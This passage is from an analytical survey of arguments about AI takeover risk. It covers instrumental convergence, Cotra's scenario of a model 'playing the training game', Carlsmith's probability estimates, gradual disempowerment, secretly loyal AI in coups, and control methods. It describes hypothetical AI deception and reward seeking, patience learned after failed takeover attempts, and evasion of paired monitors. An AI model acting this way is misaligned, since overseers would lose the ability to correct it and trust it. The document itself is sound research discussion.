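Thorstad objects that counting possible goals in this way is a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose engineers add "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland adds eight outcomes to the simplified example, there are eleven in all, and a random ranking puts one of the eight on top 8 times out of 11. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to count sheep, and engineers could remove the danger by telling them about Dreamland. A sensible agent would presumably regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. But then the number of outcomes behind a door doesn't predict which door the agent will take, and the argument about shutdown loses its force too.

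Gallow reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. He distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he has no plans to become one, because trying would not be worth the sacrifice to him and would probably fail. An agent whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk quickly would be foolish to gather resources first.

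Gallow then supposes that an agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires and asks what it would probably do. In a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. Across wider sets of choices, he finds that it leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards options that give it more choices later. In an illustration with three options, the first tendency makes the probabilities of choosing them 38, 33 and 29 percent. These biases are slight, and he finds none towards survival, resources or technology as such. He concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default result of superintelligence.

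Critics replied that real desires are not scattered at random, since an agent would value similar outcomes similarly. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft he posted for discussion, Gallow answered that he had used the most natural distribution he could think of and asked which one he should use instead. That is a fair challenge to anyone who argues from what "most possible goals" would lead an agent to do, but it also limits his own result. Companies do not pick a system's goals at random, and if training shapes those goals, a random draw gives neither side much evidence about what to expect.

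Even the tendency to preserve goals is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require it, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. If they are right, a rational agent might let its developers correct it, though it could still have other reasons to resist.

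Tarsney offers a partial defence of the original claim. He agrees that we often can't use power to predict what an agent will do, because many options can't be ranked by power until we know the agent's goals. For instance, whether a laboratory or a large bank account gives an agent more power depends on what it wants to do. But the ranking becomes clearer near the top of the scale. An agent that can bring about any outcome can achieve its goals at least as well as it could from any other position, whatever those goals are. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which are the agents the takeover argument is about.

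Instrumental convergence identifies a real incentive to seek power, but how strongly an agent would act on it depends on what else the agent values. Thorstad notes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The takeover argument requires agents to seek so much power, and to harm everyone else so much in the process, that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad calls this "catastrophic goal pursuit". It is a much stronger claim than that agents will seek some power, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorems establish it. Hadshar had rated the conceptual case for power-seeking as relatively strong, partly because of those theorems, so the later criticism gives reason to rate it lower.

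### Why good behaviour might not be reassuring

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) describes how ordinary training could produce an agent that takes over. An imaginary company, Magma, wants its model, Alex, to do everything a human scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate people at work. It then practises a vast range of tasks, scored by human judges and automatic tests. Developers already used all these methods in 2022, and Magma applies them to a larger model and harder tasks.

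Training favours whatever behaviour earns Alex a high score. Usually that is honest, competent work, but the judges sometimes make mistakes, and then Alex can score better by telling them what they already believe. Cotra suggests that a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s would have scored higher by concealing that the Earth goes round the Sun than by saying so. A model that understands its judges well enough to spot such occasions will outscore one that is always straightforward. Cotra calls pursuing a high score in this way "playing the training game". In the laboratory it does limited harm, like an employee flattering a manager or neglecting work that nobody checks.

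In Cotra's scenario, the danger comes when Magma puts hundreds of thousands of copies of Alex to work on research. The copies advance technology very quickly, and some of their discoveries make them more numerous and more capable. Before long, people can judge the work only by crude signs such as rising profits. If Alex is after reward, its best plan is now to seize the computers that record the reward and defend them against anyone who might change the figures. If it has some other goal, it will probably still do better without human control. Cotra accepts that Alex might want to help people, but she sees no particular reason to expect it, because many other goals would have led to the same behaviour in the laboratory.

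Suppose Magma catches a copy of Alex in a failed attempt to take control, and penalises the attempt to train Alex not to repeat it. Cotra expects this to teach Alex to avoid attempts that people can detect in time, and so to make it more patient. People would then see no takeover attempts from either a safe model or a patient one. She warns that optimists and pessimists could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results for years.

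Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if companies keep developing AI until their models could defeat humanity, if this kind of training is enough to get them there, and if the companies take only basic precautions. She assumes, but does not predict, that companies will be this reckless, in order to show what more careful work would have to prevent. She expects real events to be slower and more complicated than her story.

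The most doubtful step in her account is the one from scoring well to seizing control. Magma trains Alex to maximise its reward up to the end of each task. A system that cared only about finishing the present task well would gain little from a conspiracy that took years to succeed. Carlsmith similarly argues that to fake good behaviour in order to be released, a system must care about what happens after its release, stand to gain enough from it, and escape detection by people looking for such deception. He is unsure how common that combination would be.

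Cotra answers that companies will deliberately train models for long-range planning because it is so valuable in research. Such training could plausibly produce the ability to plan for the long term, but a model might have that ability without having long-term aims of its own, just as an architect can plan a cathedral that will take a century to build without caring whether anyone finishes it. Laboratory experiments can test parts of this question, though none can give a model a real chance to take over the world.

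Another objection is that a capable agent might have moral scruples, as most people do. Cotra doubts that scruples would prevent a takeover, because copies of Alex would live under the near-total control of people who did not share their values, and humans in that position could rebel without being psychopaths. This reply assumes that Alex's values differ substantially from ours, so it depends on the earlier argument about training and adds no independent support.

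### Whether people would get a second try

Dangerous technologies have mostly become safer because people learned from failures. When aircraft crashed, for example, investigators found out why and designers changed the next model. A successful takeover would end that process, because the people who might learn from the failure would no longer be in charge.

Failed or partial takeover attempts might still provide warnings. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems would steal money or seize infrastructure on a growing scale and that people would contain them each time. Governments and companies could respond with recalls, laws and treaties. Societies have held back from profitable technologies before, as when several countries cut back on nuclear power after well-publicised accidents and scientists refrained from cloning humans. He thinks this kind of correction could fail if AI capabilities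 rise very fast, or if safe methods cost so much that careful developers lose out to careless ones. Much can depend on whether people have time to practise with near-human systems. In the discussion of *The Problem*, an essay by MIRI, one commenter guessed, without data, that three years of such work would make a takeover look about three times less likely.

Thompson questions whether losing a contest with AI would end in catastrophe. He grants that a superintelligent system might be stronger than humanity, eager for resources and indifferent to human welfare. In his basic model, the system wants zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it or steal it. It would rather steal, but it prefers trading to being punished, so it trades if people can punish theft. He then weakens humanity's position step by step. If people can't punish the system but can move to a rival system's territory, each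 system has to limit what it takes. If they have nowhere to go, a patient system still has reason to leave them productive, much as a long-lived dictator gains more by taxing his subjects than by ruining them. Even a system with no lasting interest in humanity might pay in advance for goods that people haven't made yet, since it can't steal what doesn't exist. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the system or leave its territory, and the system is short-sighted.

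All of this assumes that people can produce something the system wants more cheaply than the system can. A superintelligence with its own mines and robots might have little reason to keep a human workforce. Thompson's better outcomes include life under an AI autocrat, which counts as a takeover even if everyone has enough to eat.

Bales's distinctions between domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement also matter here because, as Thorstad notes, a critic might accept that some disempowerment will happen but doubt that it will take its worst forms. Whether the milder forms would be an existential catastrophe depends partly on how much self-government is worth. Carlsmith objects to AI systems imposing a loss of power on people before anyone has had the chance to think it through and choose, but he does not claim that humans have a permanent right to rule over those systems.

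### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith combined these considerations to estimate the risk by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Carlsmith's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic, highly capable agents | 65% | His own forecast of AI progress, informed by other investigations |
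| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning and strategic awareness help with many tasks, though specialised systems might be enough |
| It is much harder to build agents that will not seek power in unintended ways than agents that will but still look attractive to release | 40% | Developers do not control objectives directly, but testing and limits on the agents may work |
| Some released agents seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Some developers will be careless, but earlier incidents should prompt a response |
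| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Complete disempowerment is a far larger event than $1 trillion of damage |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Likely, though he had not thought about it much |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5.1 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. He gave only the new total there, not revised probabilities for the individual premises.

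The total depends heavily on the premise that alignment is difficult. If that premise is given a probability of 10 percent and the others are unchanged, the total falls to 1.3 percent. At 80 percent, the total rises to 10.3 percent. Doubling any premise's probability would double the total, but the alignment premise stands out because informed people disagree about it so widely. The last premise, by contrast, could rise to 100 percent and add only about a quarter of a percentage point. These figures probably understate the alignment premise's importance, since anyone who thought alignment very hard would also expect more released agents to seek power and people to have more trouble stopping them.

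The estimate also depends on when one makes it. Someone who now treats the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets 9.9 percent.

Carlsmith lists several problems with multiplying the premises' probabilities. People may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true when they judge the later ones. They also tend to avoid very high probabilities, so an argument with more steps will usually seem less likely. The conclusion could also be true even if one of the premises is false, which makes his estimate a lower bound. He condensed the argument into three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent. This is close to his original estimate, but he admits that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the longer version. When he entered low and high figures for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to about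 40 percent.

In a comment on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger pointed out that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate implies roughly 95 percent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith also had doubts that the estimate might be too high, because the scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go" and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about it. His figures are most useful for locating a disagreement, since two people with very different totals can find out whether they disagree about the difficulty of alignment or about society's ability to respond.

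### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the strongest form of the argument. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their conclusion. Gallow quotes Yudkowsky as saying in 2023 that the most likely result of building superhuman AI in anything like present circumstances is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

This claim assumes that someone builds superintelligence, so it skips Carlsmith's first two premises, but it still requires the other four to be very likely. If each were 95 percent likely, their combined probability would be 81 percent. If one fell to 50 percent, it would be 43 percent. Near-certainty is therefore justified only if none of the objections to these steps has much force, while Carlsmith's more modest conclusion could still hold if several were partly right.

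Yudkowsky's confidence rests partly on the view that human minds occupy a tiny corner of the range of possible minds, so he sees no reason to expect a new kind of mind to have human aims. Gallow thinks it is fair to object that a system trained for a certain task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want some arbitrary thing. One of Cotra's comparisons offers a response. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people want companionship, money and prestige. This shows that selection for one result can leave a mind with quite different desires, though evolution, unlike an AI company, had no engineers who could inspect the results partway through and change the process.

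### Why supporters give takeover priority

Nobody could undo a permanent takeover or compensate its victims, as a manufacturer can after selling a faulty product. All later generations would bear the loss. Supporters conclude that even a few percent chance of takeover may justify more effort than common but repairable harms. This is a sound reason to take a small risk seriously if the probability is more than a guess. But a human power grab might be just as permanent, and Carlsmith deliberately leaves such cases out of his estimate, so his figure can't show which threat is greater.

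Supporters also stress that the system would work against any attempt to fix it. Carlsmith contrasts this with radioactive contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, let alone with more intelligence than the people trying to contain it. Engineers normally assume that faults will not actively evade detection. Without that assumption, many of their usual methods would become unreliable, including small-scale tests before a wider release. This point bears on whether takeover is alignment's distinctive research problem, and it holds even if a takeover is quite unlikely.

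Finally, greater capability should fix incompetence but might make takeover more likely, just as it might help the deceptive grid agent hide its readings. Cotra argues that most safety problems ease as models get better at applying what they have learned to new situations, but that the risk of takeover grows, because a takeover would be a successful use of that learning. Thorstad expects broader training to make serious misgeneralisation less likely, much as experience does in people. The two views assume different causes of failure. Greater capability should help if systems go wrong because they misunderstand what people want, but it will make them harder to stop if they understand and are pursuing something else.

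## Theories of lost control without a seizure by AI

Humans could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system trying to take it from them. Some theories describe gradual disempowerment, and others describe a power grab by humans. Supporters of each accept that the loss could be as large and as lasting as in an AI takeover, but they disagree about how much it would help to align AI systems better.

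### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano expected AI failure to be slower than people usually pictured, and he rejected the image of a malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers humanity. His account starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over a short time. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that win votes. Helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was good.

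Christiano argued that machine learning would widen this gap by searching through far more strategies than people could. Police trying to reduce complaints could suppress them and hide their own failures. Companies could raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors could be rich on paper while their advisers only persuaded them that their money was having an effect. At first people would correct such failures by choosing better measures and banning abuses. Eventually the systems would become too complex for people to judge without automated help, which would itself pursue something easy to measure.

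There might be no moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong, since many would be getting richer. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The second half of his essay describes a "bang", in which influence-seeking systems behave well until a war or another crisis leaves people unable to recover if the systems turn on them. That is a takeover, though it needs no single leader or agreed plan. Christiano expected the two problems to interact, so his slow failure is partly a path to takeover as well as an alternative to it. He attributed both to a failure to make AI systems try to do what their operators want.

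### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its instructions required. On their account, institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

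In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. People buy coffee with their wages, and other people grow and serve it to earn theirs. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people could move to others. A calculator did the arithmetic, for example, but someone still had to know what to calculate. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Expecting automation could also discourage people from training for a profession.

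Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some can't afford necessities.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems created and passed on most ideas, an ideology could keep spreading while harming nearly everyone. As an early and mostly harmless example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting.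 Sydney shows that a cultural pattern can persist in AI models, but people first spread this one because they found it entertaining.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily disregard them. Kulveit and colleagues expect a similar effect if AI companies come to supply most tax revenue. AI could also replace police officers who might refuse an order, help a government break up protests before they grow, and draft laws too complicated for citizens to understand. Elections might continue, but a government could ignore voters with fewer consequences. The comparison with oil suggests only a tendency. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and remained one, though it still needed its workers.

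### How one loss could lead to another

One institution might correct another, as when a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer need their taxes. The payments would solve the economic problem, but they would also make it more important that the state stay responsive to citizens when it had less reason to.

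AI companies could also use their wealth to win approval for further automation, as tobacco companies used theirs for decades to shape laws and public attitudes. Nobody has to plan a loss of control for it to happen this way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than by a single agent or event.

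The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe comes from an abrupt event such as an AI takeover. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises her "perfect storm" scenario, which combines manipulation, digital and biological security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. For example, years of AI-assisted fraud might teach people to ignore messages from their bank and government, so that neither could calm a panic after a cyberattack on the payment system.

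Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with institutions breaking down. In gradual disempowerment, institutions may instead work very efficiently, but for purposes that have little to do with people. Backup systems and emergency reserves could help prevent a collapse, but would do little to help citizens keep their influence over a government that no longer needed them.

Jedlička objects that both accounts allow only for feedback that makes matters worse. People would also interpret what was happening, organise and resist, as they often have with other technologies, and this could slow or redirect the adoption of AI. He takes little comfort from this, because he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. His criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and regulation and explain why both might fail.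 But their conclusion depends on how strong the resistance would be compared with the pressure to automate, and they don't estimate this.

### Whether aligned systems would warn people

Critics object more directly that if AI systems really did what their users wanted, users could ask where events were leading and the systems would tell them. Company heads, shareholders and ministers want to keep their power, so they would change course. Ordinary people could have AI representatives to look after their interests.

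Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, develops this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that even if human wages disappeared, people would still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, cheap copying could drive those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would still decide which culture to pay for.

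Davidson accepts that most people could lose out in this process while a small number of owners and officials gained enormous power. He finds it much harder to see how that small group would lose power too, since truthful advisers would warn them and they would have few rivals to negotiate with. He guesses that all humans losing power despite technically solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also expects a gradual problem to leave time for a response, whereas a coup or takeover might not.

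Kulveit replied in an online discussion that this overestimates how far leaders control their institutions. A prime minister or chief executive serves the organisation as well as directing it, and may lose the job by working against it. The AI systems in a government department would probably be aligned with the department rather than the person in charge. A citizen who asked such a system how to reverse the decline might learn that the government needed radical reform, but that the system's rules prevented it from helping. If government systems obeyed the president personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship.

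Defenders of the argument also doubt that owning capital would protect people for long. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but someone who lives entirely on investments has no other income if they are lost. It is also hard to know which investments will keep their value while technology transforms the economy.

One defender illustrated the effect of competition with two rival groups. The first asks its AI to make it as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The second asks for the same thing but insists that humans stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, the first will win, though its human members may no longer control it. A critic asked why both groups couldn't survive, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer. A warning would be useful to a cautious company, which can lose a little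 market share and carry on, but a cautious state that expects to lose a war may hand over control despite the same warning.

As a historical comparison, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, said in an interview with Wilbin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and that kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. These examples show that property and formal authority may not preserve power. But the kings' loss of power was hard to miss, since their opponents executed Charles I in 1649 and drove James II from the throne in 1688. The aristocrats and kings also lost power to other people, which is closer to the concentration of power that Davidson expects than to a loss by everyone.

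Davidson does think one version of gradual disempowerment deserves attention. In this version, AI systems are aligned well enough not to seek power but not well enough to be fully truthful or to represent their users' interests. People could gain an advantage over one another by relying on such systems, adopt beliefs that justify doing so, and choose assistants that play down the danger. He doubts that this partial alignment would last, because people would also set millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment. If those systems were good enough to make progress, the problem might shrink, and if they sabotaged the work, the problem would become the more familiar one of AI seeking power.

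### Coups with obedient machines

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine deliberate concentration of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a state has always needed other people's help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings and officials have to keep the government running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. In Moscow in August 1991, a coup collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian rulers need people to staff their security forces. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the need to persuade them.

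Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. In the most overt, a leader replaces people with AI systems loyal to him personally. A head of state who already commands the army could order that military robots obey him whether or not his orders are legal. Human officers might refuse illegal orders, but robots built only to follow the chain of command would carry them out.

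AI systems could also have secret loyalties. An executive at an AI company, or an intruder with access to its training process, could build systems that appeared to serve the army or the government but would follow that person's orders at a decisive moment. If those systems then helped to design their successors, they could pass on the hidden loyalty. An army could test such systems carefully, fail to detect the loyalty, and deploy systems that could later be used to defeat it.

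The third possibility is exclusive access, in which the head of a leading AI company might keep its best model for internal use and run many copies of it. The copies could do the work of strategists, hackers and weapons designers whom a plotter would otherwise have to recruit and trust. Perhaps few outsiders would know what the model could do, and those who did might have nothing comparable to oppose it with.

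Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, inspecting them for hidden loyalties and giving several independent institutions access to advanced capabilities. A company usually protects its systems from outsiders, but in a coup the threat may be the company's own leadership, so someone else has to be able to check what the company does.

Their argument is a forecast. It depends on AI being able to replace enough soldiers and officials that the remaining people can't stop the plot by refusing to take part. The AI must also reliably obey at least the plotter. A leader who gave poorly understood systems control of an army and dismissed the humans who could check them might make an AI takeover easier. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar danger between countries. The first state to build superintelligence might dominate all the others, but if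 it lost control of the system, the system could end up dominant instead.

### A dilemma for aligned AGI

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume an AGI far better than humans at almost every cognitive task and powerful enough to overcome humanity, and argue that it poses a dilemma. If misaligned, it might take power for itself, while an aligned AGI would pursue the goals of the people who controlled it, who could use it to dominate everyone else. Even a small group would then have more power than any technology provides today. The group could not carry out a long plan with a system that followed its own aims instead of theirs, so alignment seems to make this kind of misuse possible.

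Both halves of the dilemma can be avoided. On the first, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concede that a misaligned system might be less dangerous if its goals were limited or if it acted on a collection of habits instead of planning towards a single aim. The second half depends on whose goals the system shares. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that an aligned AGI would, by definition, do whatever its operators wanted. But if developers aligned it with everyone's interests, it would have reason to refuse an operator who wanted to rule everyone else.

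Much also depends on whether the system's goals can change. A "statically" aligned system shares people's goals now and may keep them even if those people later change their minds. A "dynamically" aligned system continues to follow whatever they want. This makes it easier to correct, but also easier for a ruler with new ambitions to redirect. A statically aligned system may resist such a ruler, but it may also resist people who have discovered that its original goals were bad. For these reasons, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the supposed dilemma is a trade-off whose size depends on developers' methods.

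### Whether every alignment method makes misuse worse

The most familiar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers use it to make models helpful and honest, which also makes them more useful to criminals. The same training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around those refusals, which a small amount of further training can remove. A more direct method, representation engineering, changes the patterns of activity inside a model. It can make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, and anyone with full access to the model can use it to do the opposite.

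Researchers also want future systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them. Corrigibility would help people fix a system that had learned a bad goal, but it would equally help someone replace a good goal with a bad one. An agent that firmly resisted misuse might be safer in this respect, but customers may not want an assistant that resists their requests.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung tentatively consider two other approaches more promising, although they assess only a few research areas. Robustness research aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or deliberately misleading inputs, so it could make safeguards harder to evade. Control methods limit what a system can do even if its goals are bad, and developers could extend them to monitor suspicious users.

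| Approach | How it could help prevent takeover | How it could affect misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Makes behaviour closer to what people want | Gives malicious users more capable help, but also teaches refusals |
| Representation engineering | Can make a model more honest or less power-seeking | Lets people with full access reverse those changes |
| Corrigibility | Lets people replace bad goals | Lets controllers replace good goals |
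| Robustness | Keeps good behaviour stable | Makes safeguards harder to evade |
| Control | Limits what a misaligned system can do | Can restrict and monitor users |

So not every method worsens misuse, but the better approaches protect more against misuse by users than by owners. A company head who decides which activities to monitor can exempt his own. This is one reason Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want safety tests to cover misuse by a system's designers, and why they put much of their hope in governance. Slowing a race between companies or requiring outside risk assessments could reduce the danger of both takeover and misuse. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, would break up a small group's monopoly and let more researchers study the model, but it would also let anyone remove the safeguards.

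Even where an alignment method makes misuse more likely, that is not a reason to abandon alignment. A method that greatly reduced the chance of takeover might be worth a small increase in the risk of misuse. Nobody yet has good enough estimates of either effect to say which methods would be worth it.

### Whether these are alignment problems

Whether these theories describe alignment failures depends on how "alignment" is defined. Christiano's slow failure counts as misalignment under his own definition, because the systems pursue a measure instead of what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to institutions as well as machines, so an economy that stops serving people is misaligned even if every AI system in it follows its instructions. Carlsmith's definition, which centres on takeover, excludes both that case and an obedient machine army.

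An economy that no longer needed people, or a dictatorship with machine soldiers, might last as long as rule by AI. It is much less certain whether these outcomes are more likely than a takeover. Davidson considers total disempowerment by slow drift far less likely than the alternatives. In a 2024 estimate that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, gave an additional 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AGI and dies out as a result. These are personal judgements about slightly different outcomes, and the gap between them shows how little evidence constrains such estimates.

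The theories differ most in the research they require. Finding a secret loyalty in a model is a technical task much like finding a goal that nobody intended, because either kind of model may behave well whenever it expects a test. Research on AI takeover could therefore help directly against the kind of coup that relies on secretly loyal AI. For gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how many major business decisions AI systems make, taxing AI revenue to support human participation, and studying how whole societies of people and machines could stay responsive to human wishes. Economists and political scientists would have to do much of that work, because tests of a single model can't show whether a government still needs its citizens.

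## The theoretical case that ordinary failures and misuse matter more

Theories of takeover, coups and gradual disempowerment all assume that AI will become capable enough to defeat people or replace them. Some critics doubt that capability turns into power so easily. They expect most of the harm to come from familiar sources, such as products that fail, criminals who exploit them, and companies and governments that use them for their own ends. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this position most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean trivial.

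### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may grow indefinitely, but for people to lose control, capable systems would first have to gain a great deal of power. Researchers who fear takeover tend to think nobody can stop capable systems from gaining that power, so they try to make powerful systems safe through alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping capable systems from becoming powerful.

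They also expect people to have decades to adapt, because organisations have to build products from a new method and then change how they work. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had barely affected productivity statistics. Factories gained much from it only after their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the staff. The risk of serious errors also slows adoption. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can kill people.

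This is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform hospitals or courts overnight, but it protects less against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in a May 2026 essay for their newsletter that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. An AI company can also put its own agents to work on research immediately, as Magma does in Cotra's story.

### Control without alignment

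Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI systems without first making their goals trustworthy. They favour methods from safety engineering and computer security over having a person approve every action, because the person would soon approve everything without looking, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. Engineers could give the agent running the power grid access only to the switches it needs, cut it off automatically when the load on a line passes a fixed limit, and make its commands reversible. They could also audit it before release and monitor it afterwards. These measures limit the damage whether the agent is confused or deceptive.

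Researchers at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, reject this argument. Their *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that control is enough without alignment and that advanced AI will spread slowly.

Their strongest reason to doubt control is Carlsmith's point that a misaligned system would work against attempts to contain it. Suppose two monitors each miss one dangerous command in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only one in ten thousand. But an agent that has learned which commands both monitors overlook can send only those, and the second monitor then adds no protection.

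But security engineers already plan for intelligent opponents. They restrict access because they assume an intruder will look for weaknesses. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a developer can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception, advantages that a bank doesn't have over a burglar. The two camps' main technical disagreement is whether these advantages would remain if the agent were much more capable than its overseers.

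### Accidents, arms races and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor give developers and the organisations that use AI the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They expect customers to reject many unreliable products and want regulation to cover the rest. They concede that a very large company might cause a catastrophe before the market punished it, for example if its agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed the data on them. Their remedy is to prevent such concentration of power.

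"AI as Normal Technology" treats arms races between companies as an old problem. American steamboat operators and meatpackers once neglected safety because other people bore the costs, and regulation can end such races by making companies bear them. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But social media companies competed to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds, and regulators were slow to act. People can usually tell when a vehicle has caused a crash, but researchers still dispute how much harm those algorithms cause. If an AI product's harms are hard to trace, companies could race in the same way and regulators could again be slow to act.

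Narayanan and Kapoor think countries are less likely to race each other at the expense of accident prevention, because a country that deploys unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents itself. Nuclear power, for example, produced no race like the one for nuclear weapons. But their analysis excludes military AI, where Rendall and colleagues and the theorists of AI-enabled coups see some of the greatest danger.

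They argue that training models to refuse harmful requests can't be the main defence against misuse, because a model often lacks the context to recognise harm. A criminal preparing a phishing attack, in which a fake message tricks someone into revealing a password, might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts and then write her a friendly email. A salesman could make the same requests. Only the criminal's own software connects the steps, so email filters and browser protections are more useful than a model that refuses to write emails. They would also guard against biological weapons mainly by screening orders for the materials.

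Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. A model that refused to look for flaws couldn't help them do this, while determined attackers could train one that didn't refuse. This supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's point that better alignment doesn't reliably prevent misuse. But Narayanan and Kapoor credit alignment training with reducing biased outputs and deterring casual offenders.

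### Misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that research could reveal whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on a collision course or not, and further measurements showed which. The chance of a nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends largely on events that haven't happened yet.

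This distinction helps with choosing research, but it doesn't justify giving a speculative risk low priority. If astronomers had expected no further measurements before 2032, a 2 percent chance of an asteroid impact would have been a good reason to prepare. The AI Futures Project also objects to setting risks aside because they are speculative.

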